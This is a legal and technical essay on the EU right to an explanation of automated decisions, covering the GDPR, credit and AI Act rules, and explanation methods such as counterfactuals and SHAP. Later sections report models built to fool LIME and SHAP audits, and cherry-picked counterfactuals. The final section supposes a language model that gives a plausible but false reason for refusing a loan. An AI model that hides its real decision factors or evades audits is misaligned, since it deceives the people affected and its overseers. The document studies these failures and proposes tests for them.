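In Germany, the regional court LG Bayreuth (2025) went further than the Court of Justice on what an explanation must contain. It held in April 2025 that a credit agency must explain which input data affect a score, how they affect it and with what weight, and that stating the general basis of the calculation is not enough. It did not accept trade secrecy as a bar to this claim. It also held that people may be entitled to compensation for non-material harm if automated processing without adequate transparency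 or control leaves them feeling powerless.

Later Austrian decisions have made it harder to use the right against credit agencies. In June 2026 the country's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), considered the case of a man whose score a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019. The company could use such scores to refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority had ordered the agency to explain the score, and the lower court dismissed the agency's appeal because the score could influence such decisions. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the lower court's judgment because nobody had established that the company had made a decision about the man based on the score, or how it had affected him. The court had already held in December 2025 that a mere possibility was not enough.

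This can make the person's case hard to prove. The German appeal court OLG Nürnberg (2025) took the view that someone who alleges an unlawful automated decision must prove that it took place. In the court's view, the credit agency does not have to describe how its clients use its scores, because it knows no more about their decisions than the person does. A customer who suspects that a score kept him from paying by invoice may therefore have to get evidence from the shop before he can demand an explanation from the agency.

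## Which decisions does the right cover?

A person can demand an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) when a controller has made the kind of automated decision described in Article 22. In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the Court of Justice divided that description into three conditions, all of which must be met: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The Austrian credit agency succeeded in June 2026 because nobody had established that a shop had used the man's score to decide anything about him.

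The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. If the points-based lender's computer refuses the applicant who scored 47 and emails her the result, the decision is solely automated. It is not solely automated if an employee sees the score, reads her payslips and is free to approve the loan anyway. Many real cases fall between these, such as when an employee sees the score and clicks "refuse" whenever it is below 50. The data protection authorities wrote in their guidelines of February 2018 that human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. The employee who always clicks "refuse" would not meet that standard, so the applicant could still demand an explanation.

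The condition about effects excludes trivial decisions. The authorities gave cancelling a contract and denying a social benefit as examples of decisions with legal effects. For "similarly significant" effects, they looked at how much a decision changes a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. Refusing someone credit or a job will usually qualify. Most targeted advertising will not, although the authorities thought it might if a company repeatedly advertised high-interest loans to someone it knew to be in financial difficulty.

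### When one company scores and another decides

The *SCHUFA* case concerned the remaining condition, that there must be a decision. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, Germany's largest private credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the underlying data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that it only supplied information to its clients, who made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

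The Wiesbaden court saw that this division of work could leave someone like OQ with no explanation of a low score, even if both companies complied with the law. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score, but it would not have to explain it if only the lender had made a decision. The lender generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and if one of its employees had looked at the file, it could also say that the decision was not solely automated.

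The Court of Justice solved this problem by treating the score itself as the decision. It read "decision" broadly, partly because under Recital 71 a decision "may include a measure", and held that the term could cover calculating the probability that someone will repay. The calculation was solely automated because SCHUFA's computers performed it by profiling. As for its effects, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

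Under this reasoning, a case can still fall under Article 22 when an employee at the lender is involved. The employee's behaviour matters because it shows how much the score affects the applicant, but the score remains solely automated whatever the employee does. The applicant can then demand an explanation from the scoring agency, which is the company able to give one. CK's claim against Dun & Bradstreet Austria depended on this, because it was the phone operator that had refused her, not the scoring company.

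The judgment also affected whether agencies may produce such scores. The Court described Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it. An agency therefore needs one of the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the people it scores, and few of them will have given explicit consent, so it will often depend on a national law that authorises scoring. Germany's federal data protection act had a provision on scoring, but the Court expressed serious doubts that it was compatible with EU law and left the Wiesbaden court to examine it.

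The Court did not say how much reliance is enough. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score clearly draws strongly on it. A lender that treats the score as one of ten factors might not, and then the same score would not count as a decision. Whether an agency owes someone an explanation can therefore depend on how the lender used the score. The person usually cannot see this, so the rulings in Vienna and Nuremberg on proof matter a great deal in practice.

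It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies within a single organisation. If a bank calculates its own score and passes it to an employee who nearly always follows it, the score could also be treated as a decision. But the Court's main reason for its broad reading was the gap in protection between two companies, and that gap does not exist when the bank holds all the information itself. A court might instead ask whether the employee's involvement was meaningful.

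### Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered that question in April 2023, eight months before *SCHUFA*. It gave three rulings on claims by drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain. The drivers were based in Britain, apart from one in Portugal, but Uber's and Ola's European companies were in the Netherlands.

One ruling concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and in 2021 a lower court accepted that this was enough human involvement. The appeal court disagreed. Staff at an Uber office in Kraków had made the decisions remotely, without giving the drivers an opportunity to be heard. The court held that Uber had not shown this involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act, so the decisions were solely automated and Uber had to explain them.

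The court thus put the burden of showing meaningful human involvement on Uber. This makes sense, because Uber knew who had reviewed each case, what they had looked at and how often they had overruled the software. A driver would have found it almost impossible to prove that the review was not meaningful.

The other two rulings dealt with routine decisions about work. The drivers wanted to know how Uber allocated rides and calculated fares, and how Ola used "fraud probability scores" and profiles of drivers' earnings. In 2021 the lower court had accepted that Ola's automatic deductions from pay met the threshold, but had found that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers significantly enough. The appeal court took a broader view, reasoning that losing one ride makes little difference to a driver, but software that allocates every ride and sets every fare largely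 determines what the driver earns. It therefore ordered the companies to explain these systems too.

The court rejected both companies' objections that the explanations would reveal trade secrets and that the drivers were abusing their right of access by making their claims together. Uber then failed to comply fully with the order on deactivations, and in October 2023 an Amsterdam court held that it owed €584,000 in penalties.

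### The Dutch fine

Three years later, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 for similar practices. The case began when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, submitted complaints from 171 French drivers to the French regulator. The Dutch authority took over because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national authorities coordinate their work, summarises the decision in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

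The authority examined incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the EDPB, Uber's system automatically deactivated accounts temporarily when it detected suspected fraud or when customer reviews were too low, and permanently if the reviews stayed low. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The authority held that these were solely automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

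This decision goes further than the 2021 judgment of the lower court in Amsterdam, which found that a temporary block did not affect drivers for long enough to meet the threshold. The authority's approach seems more realistic for people who depend on the work. A driver who cannot work for two weeks loses half a month's income from the platform, even if Uber then restores the account.

The finding about information is based on Article 13, which applies before a decision. The fine therefore does not establish what Uber would have had to tell any of the 171 drivers who asked under Article 15 why the software had deactivated their account.

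Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, compares the unusually large fine with Uber's worldwide turnover of about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR's maximum of 4% of turnover would have been €1.78 billion, so the authority imposed a little under half of what it could have. It published the decision on 21 August 2026 without dividing the fine between the two infringements or stating the total number of drivers affected. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has issued a final ruling.

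### Two rights with a lower threshold

A company can avoid Article 22 by giving a person a real part in the decision. That may improve the decision, but it also removes the applicant's right to an explanation under the GDPR, even if the software's output still influenced the result. Two newer EU laws give people a right to an explanation in some of these cases.

The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. Article 18(8) applies whenever the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". If the borrower asks, the lender must give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and how it affected the decision. Borrowers can also express their point of view and ask the lender to review both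 the assessment and the decision. The applicant who scored 47 could therefore demand an explanation even if an employee had studied her file carefully before refusing her.

Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. The rules come from a directive, so borrowers rely on the national laws that implement it and generally cannot enforce it directly against a private lender if their country misses the deadline. The directive probably would not have helped CK, because its definition of credit excludes contracts for a continuing service that the customer pays for in instalments as she receives it, and mobile phone contracts normally work this way.

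Under the directive, borrowers do not have to prove how heavily a lender relied on a score. However, the directive places the duty to explain on the lender, and in *SCHUFA* the lender generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score. A borrower refused credit because of an agency's score may therefore need both laws: the directive to ask the lender how the score affected its decision, and the GDPR to ask the agency what lowered the score.

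The other right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adopted in 2024. It applies when an organisation using certain high-risk AI systems, called the *deployer*, bases a decision on their output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

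Annex III of the AI Act lists the high-risk uses, including education, recruiting and managing workers, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. Suppose an employer uses AI to rank 200 applicants, and a manager interviews the top ten and chooses one. The employer may argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not apply, because the manager makes a real choice among those ten. An applicant ranked 150th could still use Article 86 of the AI Act, because the employer decided on the basis of the ranking.

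| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of decision | Any, if it uses personal data | Assessment of creditworthiness for a consumer loan | Decision based on output from a high-risk AI system in Annex III |
| Automation | Solely automated | Some automated processing is enough | A person may take the decision |
| Effect on the person | Legal or similarly significant | No separate test | Legal or similarly significant, and in her view harmful to health, safety or fundamental rights |
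| Who must explain | Controller | Lender | Deployer |
| Applies from | May 2018 | 20 November 2026 | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

### The limits of Article 86

Article 86 covers decisions taken "on the basis of" an AI output but does not say how much the output must have contributed. Recital 171, which accompanies it, refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, uses the recital's narrower wording to summarise the right. A court would have to decide whether the recital explains the article or restricts it. Lawyers once had a similar argument about Recital 71 of the GDPR.

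The right does not cover the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which help to run critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. EU or national law can make further exceptions. The entry on credit scoring excludes AI used to detect financial fraud, so a customer may have no claim under Article 86 if a bank's software blocks a payment as suspicious. The AI Act also does not treat a program as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote. The lender's scorecard, with its 60 points and two adjustments, would therefore fall outside Article 86, although the GDPR would apply to it if no one reviewed the result.

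Under Article 86(3) of the AI Act, the Act's right to an explanation applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. BEUC concludes that Article 86 does not apply where a person can obtain the explanation under the GDPR. Radtke argues that the judgment in CK's case left less room for Article 86 because the Court read the GDPR's right so broadly. He thinks the AI Act will matter mainly for explanations of the system's role in the procedure, such as how several AI systems interacted, which could help someone bring a product liability claim.

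Radtke also considers that the two laws cover almost the same decisions, because nearly every AI decision about a person involves automated processing of her data. Radtke is right about the processing but gives too little weight to the word "solely" in the GDPR. The manager who interviews ten of the 200 applicants has used automated processing, but the final choice may not be solely automated. Article 86 is likely to be most useful in such cases, where a person makes the decision with substantial help from AI.

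People who have been turned down will rarely know which of these laws applies to them. BEUC therefore wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain their decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation should have to say why within a short, fixed period. Otherwise an organisation could refuse as deployer by saying that the GDPR applies, and then refuse as controller by saying that a human took the decision.

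The date in the table needs some explanation, because the EU changed the timetable shortly before most of the AI Act began to apply. The Council adopted the amendments on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). They left Article 86's start date at 2 August 2026 but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The better view is that people cannot use the right until then, because Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems on the Annex III list, and the provision that makes them high-risk does not yet apply. Someone could still argue that the right is already available, since Article 86 refers directly to that list.

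The amendments also delay a related duty. Under Article 26(11), deployers must tell people when they use a high-risk system from Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes that the May 2026 deal set fixed dates for this duty. Without such a notice, the applicant ranked 150th may never learn that an AI system ranked her, and she would have no reason to ask for an explanation.

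Even after December 2027, Article 86 will not apply to every system on the list. The AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin to apply, unless their design changes significantly. It sets a later deadline for those used by public authorities. An employer that keeps using an old recruitment system unchanged could therefore remain outside Article 86 for years.

### Proposals to change the GDPR's threshold

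The amendments to the AI Act came from one part of the Digital Omnibus. The part that concerns the GDPR is still under negotiation. The Commission's original November 2025 proposal for this part would have changed both Article 22 and the right of access.

The Commission wanted to turn Article 22's three exceptions into conditions under which controllers may take solely automated decisions, and to change what "necessary" means in the condition about contracts. The data protection authorities wrote in 2018 that automation is not necessary if the controller could achieve the same goal effectively in a less intrusive way. An online lender that could afford to have staff decide on loans might therefore not be able to rely on the exception. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could rely on it even if a person could have taken the same decision.

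*Beyond Simplification*, by the digital rights network EDRi, predicted that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality.

The rewording would not directly have narrowed the right to an explanation. The right would still have covered solely automated decisions with significant effects, and controllers would have owed more explanations if they made more such decisions. But the change would have limited what people could achieve with an explanation. An applicant who learns that a lender had no need to automate its decision can currently argue that the decision was unlawful. Under the Commission's wording, she would no longer have had that argument and would have had to rely on human review instead.

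The proposed limits on access requests threatened the right to an explanation more directly, because the Court of Justice had based that right on Article 15. Controllers can already refuse "manifestly unfounded or excessive" requests or charge a fee for them. The Commission wanted to extend this to requests from people who "abuse" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. It also proposed treating overly broad requests as excessive and requiring less proof from controllers that a request was excessive.

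People seldom want an explanation only to protect their data. CK wanted a phone contract, and the Uber drivers wanted their work back. In October 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could obtain a copy of dental records under Article 15 without giving a reason, even if the aim was to sue the dentist. The Commission's wording would have given controllers grounds to argue that requests like these were abusive. EDRi objected that the wording would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful profiling.

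The member states removed much of this during 2026. The Council presidency, which chairs the governments' negotiations, first dropped the change to Article 22 in its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2026). From April, it kept the more permissive reading of "necessary" only in a recital. A controller could cite that recital to interpret the contract exception, but a court would still have to decide whether "necessary" in the article can have that meaning.

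In the compromise text that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated in May, the presidency changed the rules on access requests. It replaced the reference to "purposes other than the protection of their data" with a test of "abusive intention", which the controller must demonstrate. It also dropped the passages on overly broad requests and the lower standard of proof, and stated that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. The text gave examples of abuse, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, but it also added requests made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company facing a lawsuit could try to use that phrase against someone who requests an explanation to support her claim, although gathering evidence is different from trying to disrupt a case.

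The draft negotiating mandate of 22 June in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) kept the test of abusive intention. It would also exempt some small businesses and clubs from the Article 13 duty to inform people when collecting their data, unless the business or club takes automated decisions covered by Article 22. People would therefore keep their right to advance notice of such decisions.

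Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the governments settled their position on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against it. The German objections it describes were mainly about cookies. In the Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June. According to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), the draft report largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break your rights are not* notes that the report left open several issues on which the political groups still disagreed.

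In December 2026 the Parliament had still not adopted a position, but Rudl reports that it should do so in February. The United Kingdom has already gone further than the Council's texts. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with rules that allow most solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards, and keep the stricter limits mainly for decisions based on sensitive data.

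## What would an adequate explanation contain?

The judgment in CK's case requires an explanation that people can understand and use to contest a decision, but it doesn't give an example. *Going Beyond "Computer Says No"* (2026), an article in the *Tilburg Law Review*, draws on computer science and technical standards to help clarify what counts as "meaningful" information.

An invented lender, slightly more complicated than the one in the earlier sections, makes the options easier to compare. It calculates

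Score = 400 + 40 × monthly income (in thousands of euros) + 10 × years at address − 60 × missed payments

and approves anyone who scores at least 500. One applicant earns €2,500 a month, has lived at her address for two years and has missed one payment. Her score is 400 + 100 + 20 − 60 = 460, so the lender's computer refuses her.

### Four explanations of one refusal

The lender could send her the formula with each term defined and her figures filled in, so that she can follow the whole calculation and check it. The Court said that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but this one is simple. For a model this small, the completed formula is probably the best explanation available. The formula alone, with symbols instead of words and none of her figures, would fail the Court's test because she could not tell which of her data had counted or what effect they had.

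A list of reasons would be easier to read: "We refused your application because of your income, your time at your address and your payment history." This would meet the Court's minimum requirement, because she would know which personal data the lender used. But she couldn't tell whether correcting the missed payment would get her the loan. The regional court in Bayreuth would reject the list too, because it doesn't give the weight of each factor.

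The lender could instead give her counterfactuals. Any one of these changes would have secured approval:

- no missed payment, for a score of 520;
- a monthly income of €3,500, for a score of exactly 500;
- six years at her address, also for a score of exactly 500.

The Court suggested that information of this kind might be enough, and Langenbucher, in *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust*, also thinks counterfactuals might fit the ruling. They can be very revealing. PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026) describes a Finnish man who asked why a computer had refused him a loan and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

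However, a counterfactual includes only the data that would have to change. If the lender tells the applicant only that six years at her address would have been enough, she will not learn that the lender also counted a missed payment against her, so she has no reason to check whether the payment was hers. A single counterfactual can therefore be true without meeting the Court's minimum.

The remaining option is *feature attribution*, which divides the score among the items of data. It needs a point of comparison, and here the lender uses its average applicant, who scores 558.

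| | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (thousand euros) | 2.5 | 3.0 | +40 | −20 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | +10 | −30 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.2 | −60 | −48 |
| Score | 460 | 558 | | −98 |

Each attribution is the difference between her figure and the average, multiplied by the points per unit. The attributions add up to the 98-point gap. She can see every factor that counted, in which direction and by how much, which is more than she could learn from the list or any single counterfactual.

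But she can't work out from the attributions what she would have needed to pass. She would still have failed with an average income (480) or an average time at her address (490). She might conclude that she could have passed only without the missed payment, although a larger change in her income or her time at her address would also have been enough. The figure for missed payments is also easy to misread. Removing hers would add 60 points, not 48, because the 48 comes from comparing her with the average applicant, who has 0.2 missed payments rather than none.

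The lender can avoid most of these problems by combining the methods. It could write: "You scored 460 and needed 500. Everyone starts with 400 points. We added 100 for your monthly income of €2,500 and 20 for two years at your address, and took off 60 for one missed payment. Without the missed payment, you would have scored 520 and we would have approved the loan." If the lender also identifies the payment, the applicant has the information she needs to dispute it.

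### How software finds a counterfactual

Anyone can find the counterfactuals for a three-term formula by hand. For a complicated model, a program has to search for them. Wachter and Mittelstadt, this time with the computer scientist Chris Russell, set out the standard method in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). The program chooses an altered set of data, x′, that minimises

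λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data, and y′ is the score she wants, 500. The first part measures how far the altered score is from that target, and the second part, d, measures how far the altered data are from her real data. λ sets the weight given to hitting the target relative to staying close to the real data, and the program raises it until the altered score is near enough to 500. The result is roughly the smallest change that would have produced a different decision.

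Which change counts as smallest depends on how the program measures distance. A pay rise of €1,000 is a change of 1 if the lender records income in thousands of euros, but a change of 1,000 if it records income in euros. Wachter and her co-authors therefore proposed dividing each change by the item's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies between people, and adding up the results.

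Suppose the typical variation is €1,000 for income, five years for time at an address and 0.5 for missed payments. The pay rise then has a distance of 1, the four extra years 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and the missed payment 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The program would report the four extra years, because their distance is the smallest. If time at an address typically varied by only two years, their distance would be 2, and the program would report the pay rise instead, even though the applicant and the scorecard were the same. Neither result mentions the missed payment, which she is most likely to want to dispute.

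The nearest change may also be useless to her as advice. Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that a person can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger. Some programs therefore search only for changes that people can make. This helps someone who wants to apply again, but it could hide what someone who suspects discrimination needs to know. Knowing that a woman would have got the loan could not help the Finnish man qualify for it, but he could use that information in a complaint.

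### Attribution when a model is not a simple sum

Attribution was easy in the example because each item adds or subtracts points independently of the others. In many models, the effect of one item depends on another. Suppose the lender takes off another 30 points if someone has missed at least one payment and has also lived at their address for less than three years. The applicant now scores 430, while the average applicant still scores 558. The extra penalty depends on both facts, so the lender needs a rule for dividing it between them.

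The usual rule is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort among its participants. The method starts with the average applicant's data and replaces them with the real applicant's, one item at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. If the address changes before the missed payment, the address lowers the score by 30 points and the missed payment lowers it by 78. In the opposite order, the missed payment lowers it by 48 and the address by 60. An item's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. The address and the missed payment are therefore each assigned half of the extra 30-point penalty, and the attributions are −20 for income, −45 for the address and −63 for the missed payment. They add up to −128, which is again the whole gap.

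With three items there are only six orders to consider, but with 20 there are more than a million combinations. SHAP, a popular tool based on Shapley values, therefore often relies on estimates or on shortcuts designed for particular kinds of model.

Another tool, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are the explanation. For the original scorecard, LIME would recover the 40, 10 and −60 exactly. With the extra penalty, it could only approximate the model, and the approximation would depend on which altered versions it created.

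Attributions also depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose the lender compares her with its average *successful* applicant, who earns €4,000, has spent six years at one address, has 0.1 missed payments and scores 614. The attributions are then −60 for income, −40 for the address and −54 for missed payments. Income had the smallest effect in the first comparison and now has the largest, yet both sets of figures are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, lists failing to specify the comparison and treating attributions as answers to causal questions among the common causes of misleading results. For example, the −20 for income in the first comparison describes how the scorecard calculates the applicant's score. It is not evidence that she would be more likely to repay the loan if she earned more.

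### Choosing a convenient explanation

A controller that can choose among several true explanations may choose the one that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that truthfully tells a rejected woman she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded if she had been recorded as a man. The lender claims to prefer explanations that involve the fewest changes. By that standard it should have told her about gender, but it chose the other explanation to avoid doing so. The paper defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation when a better one is available under the provider's own criterion.

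They then tested whether an auditor could detect it. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, a standard set of census records, and generated counterfactuals with a program called DiCE. The version they used alters items in a person's record at random until the model's answer changes. In one test, the provider claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, but secretly avoided any that altered sex, relationship or marital status. The auditor had the code and the stated procedure. When she checked the first ten people, the results were consistent with the provider's claim. She found eight people with a better available explanation only after checking 100.

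Other tests showed that chance makes cherry-picking even harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues repeated the process with different random starting points, with and without the secret restriction, and compared the average number of changes in the explanations for 500 people. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search produced explanations with fewer changes than the unrestricted one. This could happen because DiCE stops at the first solution it finds, often not the best one. An auditor therefore can't assume that cherry-picked explanations will contain more changes than others.

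Everything the provider said about individual counterfactuals in these tests was true, so a rule that only prohibits false explanations would not have helped. The Court's minimum is more useful. If gender affected the decision, a controller that conceals this has not told the person which of her data it used. But she would have to discover the concealment with much less information than the auditor had. Hinns and colleagues conclude that standardising the procedure and making it reproducible is better than trying to catch cherry-picking afterwards. For instance, a regulator could require lenders to say, for every item they use, whether changing it alone would have reversed the decision.

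A dishonest controller can also manipulate attributions. Hinns and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers built models that discriminated in real cases while LIME and SHAP made them look unbiased. Both tools work by giving the model altered records, many of which resemble no real person. A model can be designed to detect these records and produce unbiased results for them while still discriminating against real applicants.

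Even when no one intends to deceive, attributions can look plausible while the model is unreliable or biased. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) warns of this for its own method as well as others. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues derived requirements for explanation methods from several areas of European law and concluded that existing methods do not fully meet them.

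### What explanations show about errors

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still leave a loan applicant unable to show that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish recourse from contestability in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the refusal and wants to know what to change before applying again, while one who contests it thinks the lender misjudged her and she would have repaid the loan. Research on explanation methods has concentrated on recourse, but the GDPR gives people a right to contest.

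A strange explanation can reveal an error in a model without showing that the model misjudged the applicant. Suppose LIME indicates that she would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan, which seems to be the wrong way round. Freiesleben and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such a conflict with a sound intuition means the model makes an error somewhere among people similar to her. The model may have judged her correctly and made the error about one of the others.

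The same applies to counterfactuals. If an almost identical person would have been approved, and nothing justifies treating the two differently, one of the decisions is wrong. But the lender could reply that it should have refused both. Freiesleben and colleagues are even more sceptical of a method that combines counterfactuals with Shapley values, because it relies heavily on the model's predictions for people very different from the applicant.

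Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that would justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards. The simplest is proof that the data were wrong. If the applicant can prove that the missed payment was not hers, she needs to know only what she would have scored without it. They therefore recommend letting people test the model with a limited set of alternative data. Here, the counterfactual in the lender's letter already gives her that score, 520, and it is useful because she has independent evidence about the payment.

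People can also point to relevant information that the model did not use. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, she might produce her drafts and the essay's version history. A person willing to read them would help her more than an explanation of the software's calculation.

Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell people how much different models disagree about their case. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 approve the applicant while 70 refuse her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her. That much disagreement would be a good reason for an employee to look at her application again, but it would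 not show that the refusal was a mistake, because the 70 models might be right.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people rights to these forms of evidence. Their claim is easiest to accept for incorrect data, since people can obtain their data under Article 15 and have mistakes corrected. The judgment in CK's case less clearly supports a duty to train alternative models, because it concerns the procedure the controller "actually applied".

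### Explanation and justification

Górski's objection is that technical explanations answer the wrong question. He argues that formulae, weights and attributions were developed mainly to help engineers improve their models. If a bank passes them on to its customers, the result is "regulatory fiction", in which the bank formally complies with its duty but its customers learn nothing they can use. (Experts consulted by State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) for *The explanation dialogues* also found sample explanations hard to understand and short of information.)

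Górski relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how people arrive at a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not describe which neurons fired while she was deciding the case. If she relies on an expert, she cannot just report that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard, and present the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the result. An earlier paper, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), gives this idea some support by reporting a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable.

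A justification of each factor would add something important to the lender's letter, from which the applicant learns that two years at an address earned 20 points, but not why the lender awards points for this at all. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness on the basis of income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances" that are necessary and proportionate. Time at an address is not obviously one of these, and counting it puts people who have recently moved to the country at a disadvantage. A lender that had to justify each factor would have to defend this one, whereas it could describe the scorecard perfectly without explaining why the factor is there.

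An organisation could write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how its computer reached the result. Judges can do this too, but other courts can at least review their reasoning. The Court of Justice required an account of the procedure that produced the result, so a justification can only supplement that account.

### The Dutch draft guidelines

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published 31 pages of draft guidelines on the right to an explanation, and invited comments until 26 May. The draft requires two explanations, according to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026). Controllers should give everyone a general one, usually before the decision, covering the categories of data they may use and the overall weight of each factor. A person who asks about her own case should receive a specific explanation that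 includes:

- the personal data that counted as factors in the decision;
- the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor in her case, the steps it took, and any intermediate scores or categories;
- how her data relate to the outcome.

This is more demanding than the Court's express minimum, which does not mention weights. Neither a list of reasons nor a counterfactual alone would satisfy it, but the lender's letter probably would.

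The authority also recommends presenting the explanation in layers, so that the person first sees the decision, its consequences, her rights and the most relevant data, and can then click through to the details. It cites an Amsterdam court ruling that words such as "may", "could" and "possibly" are too vague. PPC Land quotes an example of what to avoid: "You scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1." The draft's improved version says that the size of the requested loan had the greatest influence on the refusal. This is much clearer but omits some of what the draft requires, so the controller would have to put the rest in a further layer.

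For complex models, the draft discusses attributions and counterfactuals but warns that controllers may need to supplement them. It cites an interdisciplinary study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the person affected to check it. The authority thinks no technique yet provides a sufficient explanation for the most opaque models. An organisation must therefore work out, before using such a model, whether it can meet its duties. This implies that if it can't, it should not use the model to make these decisions.

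The draft discusses large language models, the systems behind chatbots, separately. These models readily produce reasons for their answers, but the authority does not accept those reasons as explanations under the GDPR, because a model cannot evaluate its own parameters or training. Its example is a model that answers "3" when asked for the square root of 9, and adds that 3 times 3 is 9. This is a good reason to believe the answer, but it does not describe how the model produced it.

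Suppose a language model refuses a loan applicant and, when asked why, cites a missed payment. That may be true, or the model may have reacted to something else, such as her name, and then produced a typical reason for refusing a loan. The lender can't tell which from the model's answer alone, but it could test the stated reason by removing the missed payment and running the application again several times. If the model still refuses her, the missed payment was not the deciding factor. If it now approves her, the test supports the stated reason, although her name might also have mattered.

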